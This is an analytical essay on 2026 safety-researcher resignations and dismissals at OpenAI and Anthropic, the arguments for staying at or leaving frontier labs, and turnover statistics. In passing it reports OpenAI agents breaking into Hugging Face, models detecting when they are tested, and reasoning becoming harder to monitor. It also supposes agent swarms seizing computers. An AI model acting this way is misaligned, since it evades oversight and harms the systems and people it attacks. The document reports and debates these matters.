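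Robinson's argument doesn't depend on a high estimate of the risk. Ruth, the invented bank-security expert who puts the chance of a worldwide catastrophe below 1 percent, could accept most of it. She knows that banks try to find the holes in a new payment system before thieves do. Robinson also asked readers to imagine autonomous agents that behave like ransomware gangs and lock hospitals out of their computers, which should worry Ruth more than extinction does.

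Robinson thought new rules and legislation would not be enough, because the underlying problem was culture. He wrote that his former colleagues were smart and "try to make good choices", but that the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He had led the drafting of OpenAI's main safety policy and so had reason to defend written rules, which makes his doubts about them more persuasive. Still, culture is hard to measure, and a company could claim to have improved it without giving anyone a way to check.

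Constantin reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. OpenAI also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Some of its conduct that autumn supports this. That same week, it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests.

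But catching one bad model with a test does not refute Robinson's criticism, since he was asking for several independent protections and more time. Most of the improvements OpenAI listed also followed the July break-in, which is the pattern he described, where the company strengthens its safeguards after something goes wrong. If one company planned as slowly as a nuclear operator, it might fall behind less careful rivals. Dario Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman had backed him, so by October the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI at least claimed to see this problem.

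Some readers distrusted Robinson's motives. 爱范儿 reports that one commenter wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have sold. Those figures would be useful because a resignation is weaker evidence of conviction if the person is already rich and gives up less by leaving. They don't affect whether trial and error guarantees failures.

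### The October 2026 dismissals

News of the dismissals came out on October 1, two days before Robinson's essay. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In a press statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, the company said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct.

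The three had all worked on AI safety for years. Korbak studied how well people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, and had helped investigate why this had become harder with OpenAI's Astra models. He was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which tests AI models for misalignment. At OpenAI he worked on the company's own investigation of the break-in and on an effort to get several companies to promise to keep their models' reasoning readable. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which the *Pacing the Frontier* statement adopted. At OpenAI alone, 394 employees signed the statement.

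On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. They write that OpenAI had encouraged staff to disagree openly and to draw on outside experts, and that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to do either.

Each of the dismissed safety team members described a different accusation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, and never in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. The head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In the letter, he and his colleagues say that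 the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was developing its internal policies as it went along, and that he made every effort to follow those in place at the time.

Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her concerned an executive's email, which the executive had let her access for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not, and that messages from both accounts appeared together in her inbox. By her account, she accidentally opened a sensitive message, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end her access.

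Balesni's account is closer to Korbak's. He had shared material with people outside OpenAI for his work on readable reasoning, which he says he did in discussion with board members and senior executives. He checked with his managers and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing the material. He thinks OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

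The three also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on September 1 about concerns that the Astra model would be harder to monitor. They said they had no reason to leak, because the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

OpenAI replied the next day that it had dismissed the researchers after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

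Much of the dispute is about whether the policies were clear, as OpenAI maintains, or still being written, as the researchers say. Both could be partly true. For example, if OpenAI had a general rule against sending technical details outside the company without written approval, but everyone expected Korbak to answer METR's questions the same afternoon during the investigation, he could have broken the rule every day with his manager's encouragement. OpenAI could then honestly call the policy clear, and he could honestly say that he had followed normal practice. The dated text of the policy and any approvals he received would resolve much of the disagreement.

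The researchers' own account does not rule out a violation. Korbak and colleagues write that they do not "believe" they went beyond their jobs, that Korbak "did his best" and that Balesni "took care" to remove sensitive details. These phrases describe good intentions, but well-meaning people can still share sensitive material by mistake. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, likewise said he had removed everything sensitive from a document before sharing it with outside researchers. The company disagreed in both cases, and outsiders can't compare either document with the accusation.

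OpenAI's account leaves out more. As of October 9, the company had not said publicly what the information was, who received it, or which policy each person had broken. It had told Forlini that there were a number of violations, but it had not publicly linked the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. This does not amount to denying Korbak's account, since a company can give a reason in private and not mention it in public. It is also unclear why OpenAI presented the three cases together. Opening an executive's email and talking too freely to an evaluator are quite different offences, and Wang's case, if her explanation is true, was an accident that she reported herself.

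OpenAI may have good reasons for saying little, such as protecting the employees' privacy, preparing for a lawsuit or not publicising the information it wanted to keep secret. But it could have described the kind of information without revealing any of it. After the news broke, Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team, agreed that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, 爱范儿 reports, but thought the type of information was crucial to judging whether such a serious and potentially damaging step was justified. A secret training method would be very valuable to a competitor, whereas evidence that a model had become harder to monitor might mainly embarrass OpenAI.

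The public evidence is too thin to show that OpenAI dismissed the three for their beliefs about catastrophic risk. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shares their view that the ability to monitor models' reasoning is at risk, and has publicly called it "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". OpenAI could therefore have shared their worry and objected only to how they pursued it. But an agreement between companies on readable reasoning requires someone to discuss unreleased models with outsiders, so a strict view of confidentiality can stop this kind of safety work even if no one opposes its aims.

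The effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend entirely on who is right. An engineer who takes over as the contact for an outside evaluator will know that Korbak lost his job, but not exactly why. The engineer's safest course is to send every question to a lawyer and volunteer nothing, which would make the next investigation slower and less informative. Wang went further, warning colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. She has an interest in seeing the dismissals that way, but clear written rules would reduce the fear whether or not she is right.

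The researchers asked for such rules in their letter. They also asked OpenAI to stop any development that would make frontier models even harder to monitor while it relied on monitoring to keep them safe. They wanted the company to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees, and feared that it would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI had not done so by mid-November, when it announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Balesni's former organisation, Apollo Research.

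## Departures from Anthropic and disagreement among people who share the belief

Several senior people at Anthropic have said publicly that AI could kill everyone, and the company asks every applicant about values in its culture interview. Even so, two researchers left in 2026 with public warnings. When the second resigned, senior colleagues who stayed said they agreed with him about the danger. They disagreed with him about the fifth proposition, that it is right to do this work inside a frontier company.

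### A company founded by people who left

Huamani (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to form the company in 2021. Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, dates the departure to the end of 2020. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Michael Froman asked him why he had left. According to a transcript in The Singju Post, Amodei began by saying that he and his future co-founders had been among the first at OpenAI to see how much AI systems gained from more computation and data. This observation explains why they thought the matter urgent, but not why they couldn't pursue it at OpenAI.

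In November 2026, Amodei gave a fuller account of his reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that he was already working on AI's risks in 2016 and wondered whether he should be in the field at all. He decided that the odds of disaster depended on how developers built AI, and that a careful company could improve them through what he calls a "Race to the Top". It could publish safety methods for others to adopt and attract good people by behaving responsibly, until its competitors had to behave better too. He was writing six years after leaving OpenAI, as head of a company competing for customers and investors, so the essay is a better guide to how Anthropic justifies itself now than to what went wrong at OpenAI.

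Anthropic's founders responded to their worries by starting another frontier company. Its staff now disagree about whether that kind of response makes the world safer.

### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, which worked on defences against misuse. His last project studied how AI systems distort people's perception of reality, according to the blog Awesome Capital (2026). He resigned on February 9, 2026, and posted the letter he had sent to colleagues.

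The letter is best known for the phrase "the world is in peril", but Sharma was writing about biological weapons and the state of the wider world as well as AI. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as writing, about Anthropic, that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He said he had seen this in himself and in society as well as in the organisation, where people constantly felt pressure to set aside what mattered most. He ended the letter with a poem by William Stafford and planned to study poetry.

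Sharma did not describe any decision he objected to, or say who had applied the pressure and what they wanted. He may have meant that executives overruled his team, or that staff worked too hard to think about what they were doing. In the letter, he did not estimate the chance of catastrophe or ask the company to do anything. A reader who already distrusts Anthropic can take the letter as a coded accusation, but it is also consistent with him leaving because he would rather write poems. It is evidence that the head of one safety team felt a conflict between values and work, but it provides very little information about what Anthropic did.

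### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was more specific when he announced his resignation in seven posts on X on the evening of September 8, 2026, Pacific time. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text and acquires most of its general ability. His job, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, was to make models more capable, and he had never been on a safety team at either company.

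Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic "is acting responsibly", but he criticised them for different reasons. Calcalist quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing they had to do it themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private.

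*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the researcher did not call either company's safety work fake, but thought it inadequate given the pressure on it. He reported no misconduct, and told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. His resignation was based on what he expected to happen under pressure: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He thought that fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify continuing. He also said that models can now detect when they are being tested, which makes any corner-cutting harder to notice.

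Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any of their equity vests, or becomes theirs to keep, and Coxon told Axios he had left after four, so he gave his up. This counters the suspicion that he was advertising Anthropic's technology to raise the value of his own shares, though he still held equity in OpenAI. His short stay also weakens his testimony. By his own account, he had known OpenAI for well over two years but Anthropic for only four months, and paddo (2026), citing the Daily Caller in *I Agree With Jacob*, writes that he joined only in July. A new recruit can learn in a few weeks that colleagues are frightened, but needs longer to learn how the company behaves when a safety test delays a launch.

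He was leaving the industry altogether and called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Forlini (2026) complained that he failed to answer the most essential question, what anyone should do about the danger. That is a little unfair, because he suggested in his sixth post that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. But he didn't explain who would impose the ban or how they would enforce it in other countries.

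### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that night that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that progress toward one was not clearly on track. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reproduces his post in full.

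Hubinger's 10 percent covers the ten years to 2036, while Coxon's warning was about what could happen by the end of 2030, so the two are less close than they look. If Hubinger's 10 percent were spread evenly, only about 4.3 percent would fall before the end of 2030. He may well think the danger is concentrated in the earlier years, but his post leaves this unclear.

Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," he added. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, Nolan reports.

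Marks's remark about seniority is an impression, since he gave no survey to support it, and the pattern has at least two possible explanations. Senior people see unreleased models and internal test results, so they may know something that juniors don't. But senior people at Anthropic are often those who joined early, when the company was small and attracted people who were already afraid. If that explains the pattern, their concern reflects who joined in 2021 and is little evidence of what the latest models can do. A company could test the two explanations by asking staff to estimate the risk on their first day and again each year. If people grow more worried as they gain access, that would support the first explanation.

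VandeHei and Allen report that some critics accuse companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from new competitors. Hubinger's reply fits that theory badly, because a company trying to promote itself would be unlikely to want an employee to announce that it has no plan for its product's worst failure.

The replies probably helped to spread Coxon's message. According to paddo, his first post had 169 million views by September 13, compared with 6 million for Jan Leike's 2024 criticism of OpenAI. Paddo thinks the difference came from colleagues' agreement. The publicity was also partly planned, since The Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before the posts appeared.

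Amodei responded on September 12 with an essay calling for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Amodei (2026) writes that he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, including at Anthropic, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment.

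But Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take adequate time to make models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, with governments helping to coordinate. Coxon was prepared to consider a ban. Amodei accepted most of Coxon's account of the danger but rejected his suggested remedy and the conclusion that people should stop working at Anthropic.

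### The two arguments

Amodei's essays and Marks's posts contain most of an argument for staying:

1. Several companies can build very capable AI, and the others will continue if one stops.
2. The size of the risk depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it.
3. A careful company at the frontier lowers the total risk, compared with a world in which that company doesn't exist.
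4. My work makes this company more careful, or its models safer, than they would be without me.
5. So I should stay.

Coxon's posts and his interview with Axios supply most of the argument for leaving:

1. Very capable AI could kill everyone, and nobody yet has a reliable way to align it.
2. A company in a race will come under pressure to cut corners, whatever its staff believe.
3. By competing, the company also makes the race faster.
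4. So a careful company at the frontier does not lower the total risk, and may raise it.
5. My work helps the company compete.
6. So I should leave.

Hubinger accepts the first premise of the argument for leaving almost word for word. Coxon could accept the first two premises of the argument for staying, because he expected rivals to continue and thought better decisions would help. The arguments differ on whether having a careful company at the frontier lowers the total risk.

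A higher estimate of the danger does not determine whether Anthropic does good or harm. In an invented example, suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20 percent without Anthropic. Its safety methods, adopted across the industry, cut that risk by a tenth, but its competition makes everyone hurry, which raises the risk. If hurrying raises it by 5 percent, the result is 20 × 0.9 × 1.05, or 18.9 percent, and the company does good. If hurrying raises it by 20 percent, the result is 21.6 percent, and the company does harm. The break-even point is an increase of about 11 percent, whatever the starting risk.

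If the starting figure were 2 percent instead of 20, the two results would be 1.89 and 2.16 percent, and the break-even point would be the same. The starting figure affects how much is at stake but not whether the company helps. Two researchers who agree exactly on how dangerous AI is, both with the strongest conviction, can therefore reach opposite conclusions about where to work.

### Evidence on the disputed premise

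In his November essay, Amodei concedes part of the case against him, writing that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He calls this a real tension, admits to many mistakes, and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He thinks the record supports the strategy overall.

The best recent example in his favour concerns outside evaluators. Amodei committed Anthropic in his September essay to giving them continuing access like that of employees. Sam Altman made his promise for OpenAI the same day, and the company reached agreements with outside assessors two months later. Anthropic's commitment appears to have made the measure hard for OpenAI to refuse, but OpenAI also had its own reasons to act after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it had already brought in METR to investigate.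 It might have done much the same if Anthropic had never existed.

Some of Amodei's own statements count against the premise. He lists Anthropic among the companies where AI is starting to build its successors, and he says less severe incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack have happened there too. Anthropic therefore contributes to the acceleration that alarms him, and its caution has not always prevented such incidents.

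Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, but it is possible to gather better evidence than anecdotes. An outside researcher could list the safety methods Anthropic published, find out when its competitors adopted each one, and ask the engineers responsible where they got the idea. The researcher could also compare rivals' training and release dates with Anthropic's launches to see whether the rivals moved their dates earlier. That would be harder, because companies rarely say why they hurried. Until someone does this research, anyone certain of either answer is probably relying on trust or distrust of Anthropic's leaders.

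### An objection to staying

Any company can use the argument for staying. If five companies each think they are more careful than the other four, all five will race, and each will cite the others as the reason. Staff also have money and friendships that depend on accepting the argument. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi makes a related complaint about an earlier essay by Amodei, which he reads as affirming a commitment to racing because others will go ahead regardless.

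Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind and is now chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution, disputes the first premise. He told Reuters that companies were "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem", according to The Jerusalem Post. He said that if you are doing something very dangerous, you should just slow down. A company has options between racing and shutting down. One that is two months ahead could spend six weeks on further tests and still launch first.

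The reply is that some competitors don't believe in the risk at all and would be glad to see a careful company fall behind. They would gain its customers and some of its ambitious recruits, and the company would have less influence on governments and the rest of the industry. This is a fair argument against closing down, but a weaker one against the modest delay Irving suggests. Amodei's essays now move some way towards Irving's position, but not far enough for Irving, who summarised the companies' version of pacing as "don't speed up a lot".

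Amodei's second reply is that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise would be more reassuring if he said what would convince him of that. Anthropic's head of alignment research already says there is no plan for superintelligence. Amodei can answer without contradiction that a safe method is possible and nobody has found it yet, but he could say the same after almost any bad result. An employee who stays because of this promise should ask which test result, by which date, would lead the company to stop.

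### An objection to leaving

When a worried researcher leaves, the company hires someone else. If the replacement is 95 percent as productive, the company loses little output, but if they are less worried, it loses a critic. If this happened often enough, frontier AI would be built by the people least afraid of it. Those who leave also lose access to unreleased models, and their information soon goes out of date.

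Coxon's case suggests that an employee can have influence by resigning. He had been at Anthropic for a few months in a job with no authority over safety, yet his resignation prompted two of the company's safety leaders to state publicly what they believed. Four days later Amodei, the chief executive, published an essay calling for a slowdown. But the resignation may not have prompted the essay. It was about 3,800 words long with a three-step plan, and more than a thousand employees of frontier companies had asked for help with pacing in July, so Amodei had probably been thinking about it for some time. Few people who resign get 169 million views, and the next researcher to leave with the same message may get much less attention.

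The objection is also weaker for some jobs than for others. Coxon's replacement would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps a rival's pretraining team, so by leaving the industry he removed a little skill from the race. Someone who finds faults in models before release does more good by staying, provided that executives act on the findings. Hubinger and Coxon might therefore both have made the right decision, even if they agreed about Anthropic's effect on the world. But safety work can also help a company compete, because a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell. Nolan reports that executives at both companies deny any inherent conflict between safety and capability.

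### Who should decide

Coxon had another reason for leaving that doesn't depend on total risk. He wrote that the final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Someone could agree that Anthropic makes catastrophe less likely and still object that its staff have no right to decide for everyone else. The computer scientist Cal Newport took a similar view of Hubinger's estimate in his response, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

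People who think the public must consent to the risks of AI have a reason to leave Anthropic, however good its safety record, as long as the company decides for itself how fast to develop the technology. If a chemical company told a town that its plant had a 10 percent chance of killing the residents, and that the rival who would otherwise build there would have a 15 percent chance, the residents may agree with the arithmetic and still want a vote. Amodei partly accepts the need for consent. He writes in his September essay that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and in November he outlined legislation to control the pace of development, but no such laws exist yet.

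### Staff at other companies

The same division appears elsewhere. Neel Nanda estimates about the same chance of extinction as Hubinger and remains at Google DeepMind, where he runs a team that tries to work out why models do what they do. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he couldn't imagine wanting a career where he was not "at the forefront of this helping it go better". He was explaining what he wants from his work more than defending DeepMind, and he could do leading research on understanding models without working for a company that builds them. He appears to rely on the fourth proposition, that technical work can help.

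Nanda gave his estimate in a series of videos by the nonprofit Palisade Research, and other contributors to the series had made different choices. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment research engineer, was still at OpenAI when he described frontier companies as racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 after finding that it was becoming more siloed and that it was getting harder to shape the technology's direction. Her experience bears on the fourth premise of the argument for staying, because a researcher may think a company does good on the whole and still leave if they no longer have any effect on it.

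Hiring people who share a fear of catastrophe therefore does not ensure that they will agree about the company. An interviewer who wants to know whether a candidate will stay should ask what would make them resign. "If the company stopped caring about safety" is a poor answer, because the candidate could always decide that it still cared a little. Ruth, the invented bank-security expert, might say she would leave if she reported a serious hole, the company shipped the model anyway, and nobody could give her a reason in writing. That answer is much better because she and her manager would both know when this had happened.

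## How to tell what retention figures and departures show

Newspapers tend to report a departure from an AI company when the person is well known or says something alarming, so the reported cases are a poor sample of everyone who leaves. Anyone judging a safety team can correct for some of this by asking six questions in order:

1. How many people left, and how big was the team?
2. How many would have left through ordinary turnover?
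3. Were the leavers free to say why they left?
4. Where did they go?
5. What became of their work?
6. Who stayed?

### Counting the leavers

The best-known count of safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. He estimated in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). By AGI safety he meant preventing future AI with roughly human or greater ability from causing a catastrophe, so his count excludes people who worked on the safety of existing products.

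A count like this needs a rule for whom to include. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 with a warning about extinction, trained models and had never been on a safety team. If a count includes him among those who left, its figure for the team's size should include every other engineer who trains models.

Company-wide figures can hide the loss of nearly half a small group. On Kokotajlo's figures, 14 of OpenAI's 30 AGI safety staff left. Those 14 were less than 2 percent of the company, which had about 770 employees in November 2023, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* (2024). By September 2024 OpenAI had about 1,700 employees, and on Kokotajlo's figures the AGI safety share had fallen from nearly 4 percent to about 1 percent. Most of that fall came from hiring in the rest of the company, since the share would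 have dropped below 2 percent even if none of the 30 had left.

### Ordinary turnover

The usual benchmark comes from SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers through public profiles. For each company, SignalFire (2025) took people hired at least two years earlier and calculated what share were still there at the end of their second year. The last two columns below convert these rates, assuming that people leave at a steady pace.

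| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent loss per year | Expected leavers from a team of 30 in eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 10.6% | 2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 11.7% | 2.4 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18.1% | 3.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 20.0% | 4.1 |

These rates cover whole companies, so a salesperson counts as much as an alignment researcher. They are based on LinkedIn profiles, which may be wrong or out of date, and they count layoffs the same as resignations. SignalFire used figures for all of Meta because LinkedIn doesn't list its AI division separately. SignalFire left out xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because it was too new.

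SignalFire (2026) gave no new rates for individual AI companies. Gergely (2026), in *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2*, listed 67, 78 and 80 percent again, but these are probably the old figures, since a new measurement would be unlikely to produce exactly the same three. The SignalFire report put attrition among engineers at 12 large technology companies at about 9 percent. If that is a yearly rate, about 83 percent would stay for two years, slightly more than at Anthropic. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because the 9 percent includes long-serving engineers, who have already chosen to stay.

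Rapid hiring makes the two-year rates less useful. The people SignalFire studied had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, and the companies are much larger now. Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies, estimated that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152 percent a year, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). At that pace the staff is more than six times as large after two years, so at most 16 percent of current staff can have been there two years ago, and the 80 percent rate gives no information about the rest.

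Zeki also compared arrivals with departures. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. The ratio also depends on how fast a company is growing, so DeepMind's could have fallen without its researchers becoming more likely to leave. If two companies each start the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100, their researchers are equally likely to leave. But if one doubles in size, it has to hire 1,100 people, and its ratio is 11. If the other grows by a tenth, it hires 200, and its ratio is 2.

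Growth doesn't explain the whole gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, though. Dividing a company's annual growth rate by one less than its ratio of hires to departures gives the share of its starting staff that left that year. On Zeki's figures, about 21 percent left each year at OpenAI and 7 percent at Anthropic. These results are rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025, but they are consistent with SignalFire's finding that people left OpenAI faster.

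### What ordinary turnover can't explain

If 67 percent of OpenAI's staff stay for two years, the chance that a given person stays for eight months is 0.67^(8/24), or about 0.875, so the chance of leaving is about 0.125. At that rate, a group of 30 would have lost 3.75 people on average from January to late August 2024. Kokotajlo's estimate implies that the safety group lost 14.

If everyone decides independently, the chance of exactly *k* departures is C(30, *k*) × 0.125^*k* × 0.875^(30−*k*), where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people from 30. Adding this up for every *k* from 14 to 30 gives about five in a million.

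Kokotajlo gave round numbers four months after leaving, so they may be somewhat off. If the number of people had really fallen from 28 to 18, the chance of losing at least 10 would rise to about 1.4 in 1,000, which is still very small. Safety researchers may normally change jobs more often than other staff, but their turnover would have to be so high that only a third stayed for two years before a loss of 14 or more had even a 1 in 20 chance.

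Another estimate of OpenAI's turnover makes the losses look even stranger. Sherwood News asked the firm Live Data Technologies how many of the 702 employees who signed the November 2023 letter supporting Sam Altman had left by September 2024. The firm found that 41 had, or about 6 percent. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose one or two people in eight months. The 6 percent figure probably understates the company's turnover, because employees who refused to sign had more reason to leave, and some who left hadn't updated their profiles.

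Nolan says the team behind AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, suffered heavy losses. Of the 29 authors Zeki counted on its paper, 13 had left by August 2026. That is almost the same proportion as in Kokotajlo's estimate, but these departures took place over the five years since the paper came out in 2021. At DeepMind's retention rate of 78 percent over two years, about 13 of 29 people would leave in five years. The departures may have hurt DeepMind, but ordinary turnover is enough to explain how many there were.

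The calculation for OpenAI rules out 30 people deciding separately to leave at the normal rate, but not a chain reaction. Suppose a team's leader has the same 12.5 percent chance of leaving as anyone else, but if the leader goes, each of the 30 members has an even chance of following within the same eight months. The team would then lose 14 or more people in about 9 percent of eight-month periods, compared with five in a million if everyone decided separately. This could happen even if the leader left for an ordinary reason, such as a better job.

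OpenAI's losses partly fit this pattern. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, and Goldman names eight safety researchers who left after them. But William Saunders had left in February, and Kokotajlo and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe in April, so the two resignations can't have set off every departure. Sutskever had stopped working at the company the previous November, which might have started the departures earlier.

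People can follow a departing leader for many reasons, so calling the departures a chain reaction doesn't explain them. They may have lost the only person who could get them compute, or the leader may have offered them jobs. Kokotajlo said the departures weren't coordinated and described "people sort of individually giving up". Resignation dates could narrow down the reasons. If most people resigned just after a budget meeting, a lack of compute would be a likely reason, while a cluster a few weeks after Leike joined Anthropic would suggest recruitment.

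### What leavers were free to say

Until late May 2024, a former OpenAI employee's silence was almost useless as evidence. That month the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company's exit agreement included a lifelong non-disparagement term, a promise not to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed broke it, according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

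People who refused to sign risked losing equity that had already vested. Business Insider points out that equity is often most of what a technology worker earns. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called threatening to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI reversed the policy on May 23. It told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed, according to NBC Los Angeles (2024). It also dropped the non-disparagement term from its standard exit papers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports.

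OpenAI's assurance that it had never taken anyone's vested equity may well be true, but a company doesn't need to carry out a threat that frightens people into signing. Kokotajlo refused to sign even though he expected to lose his equity, which is strong evidence of conviction whether or not he lost it. Quartz reported that he did, though OpenAI's letter implies that he could keep it.

Altman said of the equity provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then published company documents that cast doubt on this, including one from April 2023 with his signature. Executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely, though. In 2025, 12 former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew. Markov had left OpenAI in 2024 and by then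 worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

An invented example shows how much the agreement mattered to outsiders. Suppose half of all leavers have serious worries about safety, and 60 percent of the worried ones say so in public if they are free to. A leaver who says nothing then has a 29 percent chance of being worried, so silence is mildly reassuring. If the agreement cuts the share who speak to 5 percent, that chance rises to 49 percent, which is so close to the original 50 percent that an outsider learns almost nothing from the silence.

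The release didn't immediately make silence easier to interpret. OpenAI made an exception where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Senior people are more likely to negotiate such terms, and they also know the most. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a blog post from the time, estimated that the agreements had silenced hundreds of people and noted how few had publicly confirmed their release. Its title refers to the "warrant canary", a notice in which a company states that it has never received a secret order to hand over customers' data. If the notice disappears, customers can guess that the company has received one. In the same way, an outsider can ask former employees whether they are free to criticise the company, and treat a refusal to answer as a possible sign that they aren't.

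Even people who are free to criticise a company usually owe it confidentiality. They can call its testing careless but can't publish the test results that convinced them. On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected to this in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it focuses on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them didn't involve breaking the law.

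The letter's signatories asked companies to give up non-disparagement terms that cover risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked for a culture in which people could criticise in public, as long as they protected trade secrets. If no adequate anonymous process existed, they said, staff should be free to disclose even confidential information publicly.

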